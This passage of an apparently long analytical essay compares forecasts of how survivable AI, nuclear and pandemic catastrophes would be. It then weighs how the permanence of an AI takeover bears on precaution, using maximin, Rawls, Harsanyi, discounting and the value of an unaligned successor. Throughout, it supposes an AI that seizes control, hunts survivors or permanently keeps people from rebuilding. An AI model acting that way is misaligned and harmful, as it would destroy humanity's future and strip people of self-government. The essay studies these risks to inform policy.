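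A disease that killed only people would leave some hope that another intelligent species would evolve and build a good civilization, but a surviving AI could prevent that. This matters to someone who values any good civilization, but for someone who cares only about people and what they have made, the AI would add nothing to the loss once everyone was dead.

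## Do forecasters expect AI catastrophes to be harder to survive?

Most groups of forecasters that have given probabilities for both catastrophe and extinction think a nuclear catastrophe is more likely than an AI catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would be more likely to end in extinction. They disagree more about engineered diseases, and none of them has seen a catastrophe of any of these kinds.

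### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 80 experts on global risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events a year or two away. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could win money for persuading others. Few changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

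The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. They left questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament, because participants' explanations of how a disease might kill everyone could have helped someone who wanted to cause harm. Participants answered those questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament.

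The table shows median forecasts for 2100. The figures for AI come from Hadshar, those for nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute, and those for engineered pathogens from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* by Williams. The last column divides the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe.

| Group | Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
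| Superforecasters | AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Superforecasters | Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Experts on each risk | AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Experts on each risk | Nuclear weapons | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Experts on each risk | Engineered pathogens | 3% | 1% | 33% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Their ratio of extinction probability to catastrophe probability is therefore about ten times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons. The experts' ratio is less than four times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons, and is higher for engineered pathogens than for AI.

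Only seven experts on biological risks answered the final survey, so the 33 per cent figure is weak evidence. Williams suggests that some of them may have been thinking of an AI that deliberately releases a pathogen, in which case the two causes overlap. Even so, a catastrophe can be hard to survive even if its cause doesn't last, for example if someone designs a disease to reach everybody.

The ratios also depend on the deadline. Superforecasters' ratio for AI is 1 per cent for 2030, 4 per cent for 2050 and 18 per cent for 2100. They may have expected later systems to be more dangerous. But their ratio for nuclear weapons also rises, from 0.2 to 1.9 per cent, so part of the increase for AI may come from survivors having more time to die out.

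### Why the ratios are only a rough guide

For a single forecaster, dividing the two probabilities gives the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction, as long as every extinction also counts as a catastrophe. Dividing one group median by another can give a figure that nobody in the group believes. Suppose there are three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Forecaster's own ratio |
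|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| B | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Median | 2% | 0.1% | 1% |

The ratio of the medians is 0.1 / 2, or 5 per cent. But two forecasters think 1 per cent of catastrophes would end in extinction, and the third thinks 90 per cent would.

The 2100 deadline is also a problem, because a war in 2095 whose survivors died out in 2150 would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

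Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate. One reader of the tournament report pointed out that when the Institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, instead of as a percentage, their answers were about a million times lower. An employee of the Institute thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, because they had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the risks. Even a much smaller effect could change the ratios greatly. If superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI were ten times too high and their figure for catastrophe were right, the ratio would be 1.8 per cent instead of 18 per cent.

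The organisers could not check forecasts for 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at this gave median forecasts of 1.82 per cent for an AI catastrophe and 0.088 per cent for extinction, a ratio of 5 per cent. The ratio for the best fifth of AI experts, only five people, was 8 per cent. People who did well at this task may be better forecasters, but Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

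### Asking about survival directly

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, asks its users directly what would happen if a catastrophe occurred. In its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), 241 forecasters give a 45 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the human population by 95 per cent or more. The corresponding figures on Metaculus are 5 per cent for a nuclear catastrophe (*Ragnarök Question Series*, 2018) and 7 per cent for a biological one.

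The gap between AI and the other two causes is large, but the AI figure is unstable. It was 68 per cent when 226 people had answered the question, according to Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*. Metaculus now gives 45 per cent, with a range of 13 to 86 per cent.

Metaculus forecasters also appear to expect AI catastrophes to be harder to survive than biological or nuclear ones. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists their September 2023 forecasts of catastrophe and near-extinction from each cause, weighted towards users with better records. Dividing the probability of near-extinction by the probability of catastrophe implies that a catastrophe, if it happened, would have a 55 per cent chance of leading to near-extinction if caused by AI, 5 per cent if caused by biotechnology and 2 per cent if caused by nuclear war.

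Losing 95 per cent of the population would still leave 400 million people, many more than needed to repopulate the planet. The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses the tournament's stricter threshold, and 76 forecasters give that outcome a 2 per cent chance.

Some users have joked that forecasters should enter the lowest possible number on extinction questions, since nobody would be left to lose points if they were wrong. Others reply that hardly anyone expects to be collecting points in 2100. If this reasoning affects forecasts, it probably lowers them for all three causes, so it wouldn't explain why the figure for AI is so much higher.

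### The sceptics' reason

The tournament's sceptics argued mainly that killing nearly everyone is very hard. One team, whose arguments Hadshar quotes, pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number about 10,000, twice the threshold for extinction. Another thought that even an AI whose goal was to make paperclips would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for materials. A third argued that an AI would have no reason to exterminate people in remote places, just as it would have no reason to exterminate raccoons. RAND's later study treated isolated communities as a major obstacle to extinction for similar reasons.

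This argument helps explain why the forecasts of extinction are so low, but not why the ratio is higher for AI than for nuclear weapons. Forecasters also mentioned the Arctic and remote Pacific islands when discussing nuclear war. Unlike a missile, though, an AI might search for people who had been overlooked. Participants who were more worried about AI added that it could invent weapons nobody has thought of, or kill people as a side effect of changing the planet to suit its machines.

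The sceptics may be right about extinction and still underestimate how much humanity would lose. An AI might ignore the people of the Sahara because they posed no threat, then stop them when they began to build power stations. A forecaster who expected this would give a low probability of extinction and a high probability of permanent disempowerment, but the tournament recorded only the extinction forecast. The ratio could therefore be the same whether survivors were free to rebuild or an AI would guard them forever.

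### Forecasts that include permanent loss

In April and May 2023, the Institute ran a follow-up study that used a broader definition of existential catastrophe. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Their definition included extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year (about a hundredth of its size in 2022), for at least a million years.

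Over eight weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The sceptics' final figure is lower than the 0.38 per cent that superforecasters in the tournament had given for extinction alone, even though existential catastrophe is a broader category. But the organisers chose these participants because they disagreed, so comparing their forecasts with the tournament's cannot show how much risk the possibility of unrecoverable collapse adds.

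This definition would cover a few thousand villagers whom an AI kept from rebuilding, but not billions of people living comfortably under an AI's permanent control if the economy stayed large enough.

Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most economically useful mental work by 2100. They disagreed about whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI, and about when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date for this was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. The sceptics' tiny figure for 2100 therefore partly reflects their views on timing, and it doesn't imply that they would expect people to recover from a takeover.

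A survey in February 2026 asked directly about disempowerment. The respondents were leading figures in AI safety and related fields whom the organisers had invited to a meeting on existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent.

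People who choose to work on these dangers are likely to think them serious, and one critic complained that the organisers had favoured a particular set of views. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what experts in general believe. It also covers every cause, and the survey had no matching question about catastrophes, so there is no ratio to calculate. The comments are more useful. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Others counted disempowerment only if human values had also lost their influence.

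### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026, using the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert sees a 10 per cent chance that it causes a catastrophe by 2100. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the figure is 2 per cent.

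The Institute also divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by that expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause, which avoids the problem with medians. The median expert attributes 67 per cent of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30 per cent if it is slow. These shares don't measure how many people would survive.

The chance of surviving an AI catastrophe could affect the risk of extinction nearly as much as the speed of AI progress does. If a quarter of AI catastrophes ended in extinction, as the experts' ratio from 2022 suggests, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would mean a 2.5 per cent chance of extinction. If AI catastrophes were only as hard to survive as the experts thought nuclear ones were, the chance of extinction would be 0.7 per cent. Slow progress would reduce it from 2.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

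The 2022 forecasts are already out of date on AI progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress AI made on four tests, and experts had given 24.6 per cent. Superforecasters had also given AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups on its current panel have raised their expectations of AI's impact since 2025.

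Faster progress may not change the ratio, because people surprised by it might raise their forecasts of catastrophe and extinction together. The known answers to the short-term questions also don't show whose view of the long-term risks to trust, because participants who did better on those questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

### Forecasting something that has never happened

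Some forecasters estimated nuclear risk with a rule of thumb for events that have never occurred. If something has failed to happen in *n* independent trials, then with 95 per cent confidence

chance per trial < 3 / *n* (approximately)

By 2022, 77 years had passed since Hiroshima without a nuclear catastrophe as the tournament defined it. The rule of three therefore gives an upper limit of 3 / 77, or about 4 per cent, on the annual probability of one. That limit is consistent with almost any forecast of the risk over the rest of the century.

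Estimating the chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction would require past AI catastrophes to count as trials. There have been none, so *n* is zero and the rule gives no limit. The same is true of nuclear catastrophes and engineered pandemics. But humanity has survived many plagues, and participants gave natural diseases much lower ratios, 0.2 per cent among superforecasters and 1.2 per cent among experts.

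Forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts and Metaculus users all imply that AI catastrophes would be harder to survive than nuclear ones. This is some evidence that the contrast seems reasonable to people who have thought about it, including many who consider extinction very unlikely. But the three groups had heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common.

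The median expert on the Institute's panel sees a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. People could learn a good deal from a smaller disaster like this about how AI systems fail, but very little about whether anyone could rebuild under an AI that had taken over the world.

The ratios also combine different reasons for pessimism. A forecaster who expects an AI to kill everyone within a week and then break down could give the same number as one who expects it to hunt survivors for centuries. It would be better to ask forecasters how likely it is that, if a million people were still alive after an AI takeover, their descendants would run an industrial civilization within a thousand years. Forecasters could answer the same question for a nuclear war that left a million people alive, and the difference between their answers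 would show how much they thought the AI's survival mattered.

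## How much does losing recovery add to the case for precaution?

An irreversible loss seems to justify more caution than one people can repair, but how much more depends on how people make decisions. Someone who considers only the worst possible outcome may make the same choice whether or not survivors could rebuild. For someone who multiplies each loss by its probability, permanence may matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on how much weight they give to the distant future.

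### Choosing by the worst outcome

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government must decide whether to let companies build a much more capable AI. The table gives each outcome an invented value, on a scale where 100 is a flourishing future with the AI's help and 0 is the permanent loss of humanity's future.

| Option | If people can control the AI | If the AI would take over | Worst outcome |
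|---|---|---|---|
| Build it | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold off | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Under maximin, the government holds off because 80 is better than 0. It would hold off whether the chance of a takeover was one in two or one in a billion, since maximin doesn't use probabilities.

If survivors of a takeover could eventually recover, the worst outcome of building might be worth 50 instead of 0. The government would still hold off, because 80 is also better than 50. In this example, losing recovery makes no difference to the choice.

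Losing recovery can make a difference when both options might end in catastrophe. Holding off could leave the world exposed to a nuclear war that the AI would have helped to prevent. If people could recover equally well from the war and from a takeover, maximin would give a tie. If they could recover only from the war, the government would hold off. But if holding off also carried some chance of extinction, however small, both options would have a worst outcome of 0 and maximin would again give a tie.

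### Rawls's three conditions

Maximin is best known from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), John Rawls asks which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. He compares the principles he favours to those a person would choose if an enemy were to assign their place.

Rawls does not recommend maximin for every decision, and he discusses a well-known problem with it. One option pays either 0 or *n*, and the other pays either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 1,000, someone following maximin gives up a possible 1,000 to make sure of getting at least a thousandth. At some point, as *n* grows, this becomes irrational. Rawls thinks the rule is plausible only in situations with three features, and most plausible when all three are present to a high degree:

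1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are very unreliable.
2. The person choosing cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The rejected options have outcomes that the person can hardly accept.

An AI that prevented recovery would bear on the third condition. But a takeover that killed billions of people would be unacceptable, and so meet that condition, even if the survivors' descendants rebuilt everything within 500 years. Permanence matters more in a takeover that kills few people. The survivors might tolerate ten years of rule by a competent machine if they could then remove it, but not the same rule forever.

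Permanence also makes the choice more like the one Rawls described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that he thought maximin was rational there partly because people could never repeat or renegotiate their choice. A government that permanently lost control of an AI it had built could not try again either.

None of this shows that the probabilities are unreliable or that people care little about what AI could give them.

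The claim that the probabilities are unreliable is fairly easy to defend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the worried group's final estimate of the risk was more than 160 times the sceptics'. When informed people disagree that much, a precise figure deserves little trust. But unlike the people in Rawls's thought experiment, they are not completely ignorant of the probabilities.

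Ignorance can be a reason for caution if most surprises are unpleasant. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes the economists Grant and Quiggin as saying that a comparison based only on known risks will then underestimate the downsides of the less familiar option. Advanced AI could also bring pleasant surprises, such as an unexpected cure for a disease, so the argument holds only if there is some reason to think that the bad surprises would be more common or more serious.

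According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later said that the first condition played only a minor role and that the other two were crucial. If he was right, the argument for applying maximin to AI depends heavily on whether people could be content without the benefits of more advanced systems.

### Gardiner's principle and Harsanyi's objection

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's three conditions to defend a precautionary principle, mainly for environmental problems. He would apply maximin when all three hold and the outcomes considered are realistic. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (2024), Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter call his paper seminal and report growing support for a precautionary principle limited to possible catastrophes.

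The requirement of realism keeps people from taking precautions against every disaster they can imagine. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, describes how to combine it with the common idea that a worse danger needs less evidence. The danger must first meet a minimum standard of plausibility, and only then does its severity lower the evidence needed to act. Fears that 5G phone networks would ruin people's health do not meet this standard because they have no credible scientific basis, so the severity of the feared harm makes no difference.

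The same test applies to a surviving AI. However terrible permanent suppression would be, the case for precaution still needs evidence that an AI could take over, keep running and have a reason to stop people from rebuilding. A takeover could be realistic even if one lasting ten thousand years is not.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI already meets international law's standard for precaution, "threats of serious or irreversible damage". It bases this on the alarm of many leading experts and warns that governments may respond too late if they wait for conclusive proof. Small island states made a similar argument in the climate negotiations of the 1990s, when the evidence that people were warming the planet was weaker than it is now.

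Expert alarm is some evidence that the danger is realistic, though the experts disagree widely. Because of the word "or" in the legal phrase, a serious threat would qualify even if people could recover from it. Permanence matters more in deciding which precautions are proportionate. A serious but reversible danger might justify compulsory safety tests, while a ban on the most capable systems would be easier to defend if a mistake could never be undone.

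The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, rejects maximin altogether. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent job in Chicago that can only be reached by plane. Because dying in a crash is worse than having a poor job, maximin requires the New Yorker to stay, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

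Rawls's restrictions exclude this example. Airlines know roughly how often planes crash, and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job, so the first two conditions fail. Harsanyi also argues that maximin gives sensible advice only when the option it picks has an expected value (the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities) about as high as any other. If the gains from building an AI were small and a takeover were terrible and reasonably likely, comparing expected values would also favour holding off, so maximin would add nothing.

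A rough range of probabilities is often enough for the calculation, which weakens the objection from defenders of maximin that nobody has a good estimate. If building the AI is the worse choice at every takeover risk between 1 and 20 per cent, the government does not need to know which figure is right. Maximin is most useful when the better choice changes within the range, but that is also when ignoring the probabilities is hardest to defend.

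Other critics doubt that any single rule can capture what people mean by precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that two plausible versions of precaution are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

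Such trade-offs are awkward in AI development. A government that refuses every increase in catastrophic risk must block a useful medical system that adds a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. But if it accepts an extra one-in-a-million risk for each useful product, 10,000 products will together add a risk of about 1 per cent.

### Giving the worst case extra weight

People can give the worst case extra weight without ignoring other outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) describes such views and bases precaution on risk aversion rather than a dislike of unknown probabilities. Someone who holds such a view can therefore be cautious even about a risk whose probability is known.

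The difference shows up in how large a risk of takeover each rule allows. Let *q* be the probability of a takeover, *s* the value of holding off and *w* the value of the future after a takeover. The expected value of building the AI is 100(1 − *q*) + *wq*, so building is the better choice only if

*q* < (100 − *s*) / (100 − *w*)

If *s* is 80, the highest acceptable risk is 20 per cent when nobody can recover (*w* = 0) and 40 per cent when recovery raises *w* to 50. One simple way to give the worst case extra weight is to square the probability of the good outcome. A 90 per cent chance of keeping control then counts as 81 per cent.

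| Rule | Highest acceptable risk if people could recover | Highest acceptable risk if they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 40% | 20% |
| Extra weight on the worst case | 23% | 11% |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 |

Losing recovery halves the acceptable risk under both rules that use probabilities. The acceptable risk under maximin is zero either way. The argument about a surviving AI is therefore more useful to people who weigh probabilities than to strict followers of maximin, who would forbid any risk of a sufficiently bad takeover even if recovery were possible.

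### How much do people care about AI's benefits?

All these figures assume that a future without the new AI would be worth 80 per cent as much as one with it. Vermeer would dispute that. In Scientific American, he argues that shutting AI down because it might cause extinction would make sense only if people cared little about its benefits, and they care a great deal. He thinks they should not give up those benefits to avoid a possible but highly uncertain catastrophe, even extinction. He is in effect denying Rawls's second condition.

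Vermeer is already talking about extinction, which is permanent, so pointing out that a takeover would also be permanent does not answer him. But the argument about recovery does add a wider range of disasters. His study set aside catastrophes that left survivors, and some of those would also be permanent if an AI kept the survivors from rebuilding.

He still supports some precautions, none of which requires anyone to give up AI. He recommends AI safety research even to people who doubt that AI could cause extinction, because it would also reduce smaller and more certain harms. He also favours cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching for new pandemics.

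People might also be able to delay AI's benefits instead of losing them. Suppose humanity would otherwise have 10,000 good years, and waiting 20 years for a safer system uses up 20 of them, or 0.2 per cent. If the risk of a permanent takeover is now 5 per cent, the wait is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 4.8 per cent.

Delay looks worse to the people who would die during it. About 60 million people die each year, so 600 million would die in a ten-year delay. If AI could have saved one in ten of them, the delay would lose 60 million lives. Lowering the chance of a takeover that kills all 8 billion people by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, so a delay that did this would save slightly more lives than it lost, even without counting future generations. If AI could have saved half of the 600 million, the delay would have to lower the risk by nearly four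 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost.

A delay does no good if nobody uses it to make AI safer, or if a less careful country builds the system anyway. A permanent delay would be a different policy, and it might deprive humanity of much of its potential, which is close to what Bostrom means by an existential catastrophe.

How much anyone should risk for AI's benefits also depends on whether there is a limit to how good life can get. Growiec and Prettner model a planner who acts on behalf of humanity. With realistic aversion to risk, the planner would pay a lot to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and may refuse to develop AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task if some risk remains. The planner might develop it despite the risk only if well-being can rise without limit as people get richer, and even then would pay a lot for safety.

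A made-up example shows how much this assumption affects the result. Let *c* be a person's income as a multiple of the level at which life is barely worth living, and let death have a value of zero. Suppose *c* is now 10, and AI would raise it to 10,000.

If well-being is 1 − 1/*c*, it can never exceed 1. It is already 0.9, so nobody should accept more than about a 10 per cent risk of death for any increase in income. If well-being is the natural logarithm of *c*, it rises from 2.3 to 9.2, and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of killing everyone would break even. Few people would take that gamble, which suggests that extra wealth adds less to a good life than the logarithm implies and supports a weaker version of Rawls's second condition. But AI might also prevent early deaths, which people care about much more than a larger house.

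### Expected value and the distant future

Someone who rejects maximin still has a reason to treat a permanent loss as worse than a temporary one, because it lasts longer. Suppose humanity has 10,000 years ahead of it, each equally valuable, and a disaster wipes out the value of every year until people recover. If they recover after 300 years, they lose 300 years of value, but if they never recover, they lose all 10,000, about 33 times as much.

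Discounting reduces this difference by giving less weight to later years. If each year counts for slightly less than the one before, at an annual rate *r*, a loss that lasts *t* years is equivalent to losing

(1 − *e*^(−*rt*)) / *r*

years at their present value. The last column below compares an AI catastrophe with a nuclear one that has the same probability and causes the same loss until people recover. It uses the illustrative chances of recovery from the model of hunted survivors: 15 per cent against a long-lived AI and 98 per cent with no opponent.

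| Annual discount rate | A permanent loss compared with a 300-year loss | The AI catastrophe compared with the nuclear one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 times as bad | 17 times as bad |
| 0.1% | 3.9 times as bad | 3.2 times as bad |
| 1% | 5% worse | 4% worse |
| 3% | 0.01% worse | 0.01% worse |

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a year of life 300 years from now counts for a twentieth as much as a year today. So nearly all the measured loss comes from the first three centuries, which both disasters would ruin.

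Whether such a rate is reasonable depends on the reason for it. Economists often discount future income because they expect people to be richer and to need each extra dollar less, but that doesn't apply to a disaster that leaves people poor or dead. A child born in 2400 would suffer from hunger as much as one born today, which counts against discounting simply because some people care less about later generations. A better reason is that something else might end humanity first. If the chance of this is 0.1 per cent every year, a rate of 0.1 per cent is appropriate even for someone who values all generations equally. At that rate, a permanent loss is still several times worse than one followed by recovery.

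With a discount rate of zero, expected-value reasoning can lead to conclusions much like those Harsanyi found absurd in maximin. Eight billion people living for 10,000 years would live 80 trillion years in total. A one-in-a-million chance of losing all of that is an expected loss of 80 million years, or a million 80-year lives. If humanity could last for a billion years or spread to other planets, even a far-fetched danger could outweigh almost any present need. People who reason this way need something like Hopster's minimum standard of plausibility too, or at least need to be very careful about where they get their small probabilities.

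### What if the AI builds something valuable?

So far, a permanent takeover has counted as the loss of everything worth having. This could be wrong if the AI created a civilization of its own, perhaps with art, friendships and discoveries that people could not imagine.

AISafety.info doubts that joy or consciousness would be useful to an AI. It argues that if the members of this civilization did lead good lives, that would be a coincidence unless their values had grown out of human ones. The article accepts that the future need not follow people's present opinions, since people have changed their minds about moral questions before and may yet decide that some of today's values are wrong. But an AI that was good at achieving its goals would not necessarily revise its values in the same way.

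Consciousness could be more useful than this suggests. Evolution produced it in at least one species, and pain helps animals avoid injury. An AI might build workers with similar feelings if that were an efficient way to control them. But if the workers could suffer and the AI did not care, its civilization could be worse than no civilization at all.

In 2018 Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI, meaning one that is not trying to do what people want, would be morally valuable. He proposed that such an AI would be a good successor to humanity if we would rather hand it the world than take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 100, the unaligned AI's civilization would have to be worth at least 90 to qualify.

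Christiano also separated two questions that people often confuse: whether an AI can suffer, which would be a reason to treat it well, and whether the world would be good if the AI got what it wanted. People who think of AI systems as humanity's children tend to assume it would be. Christiano thought it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

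He still believed that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His main example was a civilization that evolved inside a detailed computer simulation of Earth. Its members would not be trying to do what people wanted, but they might be about as kind and curious as people are. He called this an implausible way to build an AI and used it only to show that good successors are possible. He guessed that the value of what unaligned AIs did would make up for about 25 per cent of the value lost by building them, though he could imagine changing this estimate to zero or to more than 90 per cent. He much preferred to build an aligned AI, because that would give people time to decide what future they wanted.

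*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* objects that low estimates often come from a stereotype of an AI that wants only paperclips. Its evidence is a Twitter poll by its author, which is little help in judging whether the low estimates are wrong. The objection still has some force, because developers train AI models on a huge amount of human writing. The models might absorb human interests along with human language, and a system that did could build something better than a universe of paperclips.

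An AI that keeps people from rebuilding is probably a worse successor than the average unaligned AI. If it hunts starving survivors, or confines their descendants for thousands of years to avoid a tiny risk to itself, it evidently gives little weight to the interests of others. It might treat members of its own civilization better, but its treatment of people is a bad sign.

The acceptable risk of takeover depends on the value of the AI's civilization. With *s* at 80, an expected-value reasoner would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent if that civilization were worth nothing, and up to 27 per cent if it were worth 25. The limit would be 10 per cent if the civilization were so full of suffering that it was worth −100. If it were worth 90, even a follower of maximin would build the AI, because every possible result would be better than holding off.

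### Losses that a successor could not make up for

Many people would reject that last conclusion, because the calculation treats people as replaceable. If an AI killed 8 billion people and then created 80 billion happy machines, the machines' happiness would do nothing for the people it had killed. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their children would see the takeover as a disaster however well the machines lived.

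Others value things that only people can continue, such as families and religions. Neither a machine civilization nor a newly evolved species could carry these on.

Self-government can matter in the same way, since no successor can exercise it on people's behalf. Sienicki and Sienicki also define humanity as extinct once no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive, whatever replaces it.

How much permanence matters depends on what someone values. Someone who cares only about people alive today has a strong reason to prevent a takeover, but little extra reason to worry that it might last a million years. Someone who values human traditions or self-government has more reason to care whether survivors can rebuild, because a recovery after 500 years could restore much of what they value.

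### An empty Earth or an occupied one

A surviving AI would probably prevent another intelligent species from evolving after people died out, but its own civilization might have some value. Whether this is worse than extinction with no surviving AI depends on two uncertain values. One is the value of what the AI builds, and the other is the value of a new species' civilization multiplied by the chance that a new species would build one.

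If a new species' civilization were worth half as much as humanity's, as in the earlier example, an empty Earth would keep 9 per cent of the value of a human future. With the more hopeful 52 per cent chance that such a species appears, it would keep 26 per cent. On Christiano's guess, the AI's civilization would be worth about 25 per cent, so an occupied Earth would be better than an empty one under the first figure and about as good under the second. On AISafety.info's view, the AI's civilization would be worth close to nothing, so an occupied Earth would be worse than an empty one.

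An AI could also start its civilization at once, while a new species might take hundreds of millions of years to appear. Even a discount rate of one in a million per year would reduce the value of that species' civilization to practically nothing. For anyone who discounts the future at all, losing the chance of a second evolution is therefore a weak reason to fear an Earth occupied by an AI more than an empty one. Losing the chance of human recovery is a much stronger reason, because survivors might need only a few centuries to rebuild.

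An AI might also spread far beyond Earth. If there is life on other planets, the AI could destroy it or take the materials and energy that a later civilization would need. A nuclear war that killed everyone on Earth would not affect other planets.
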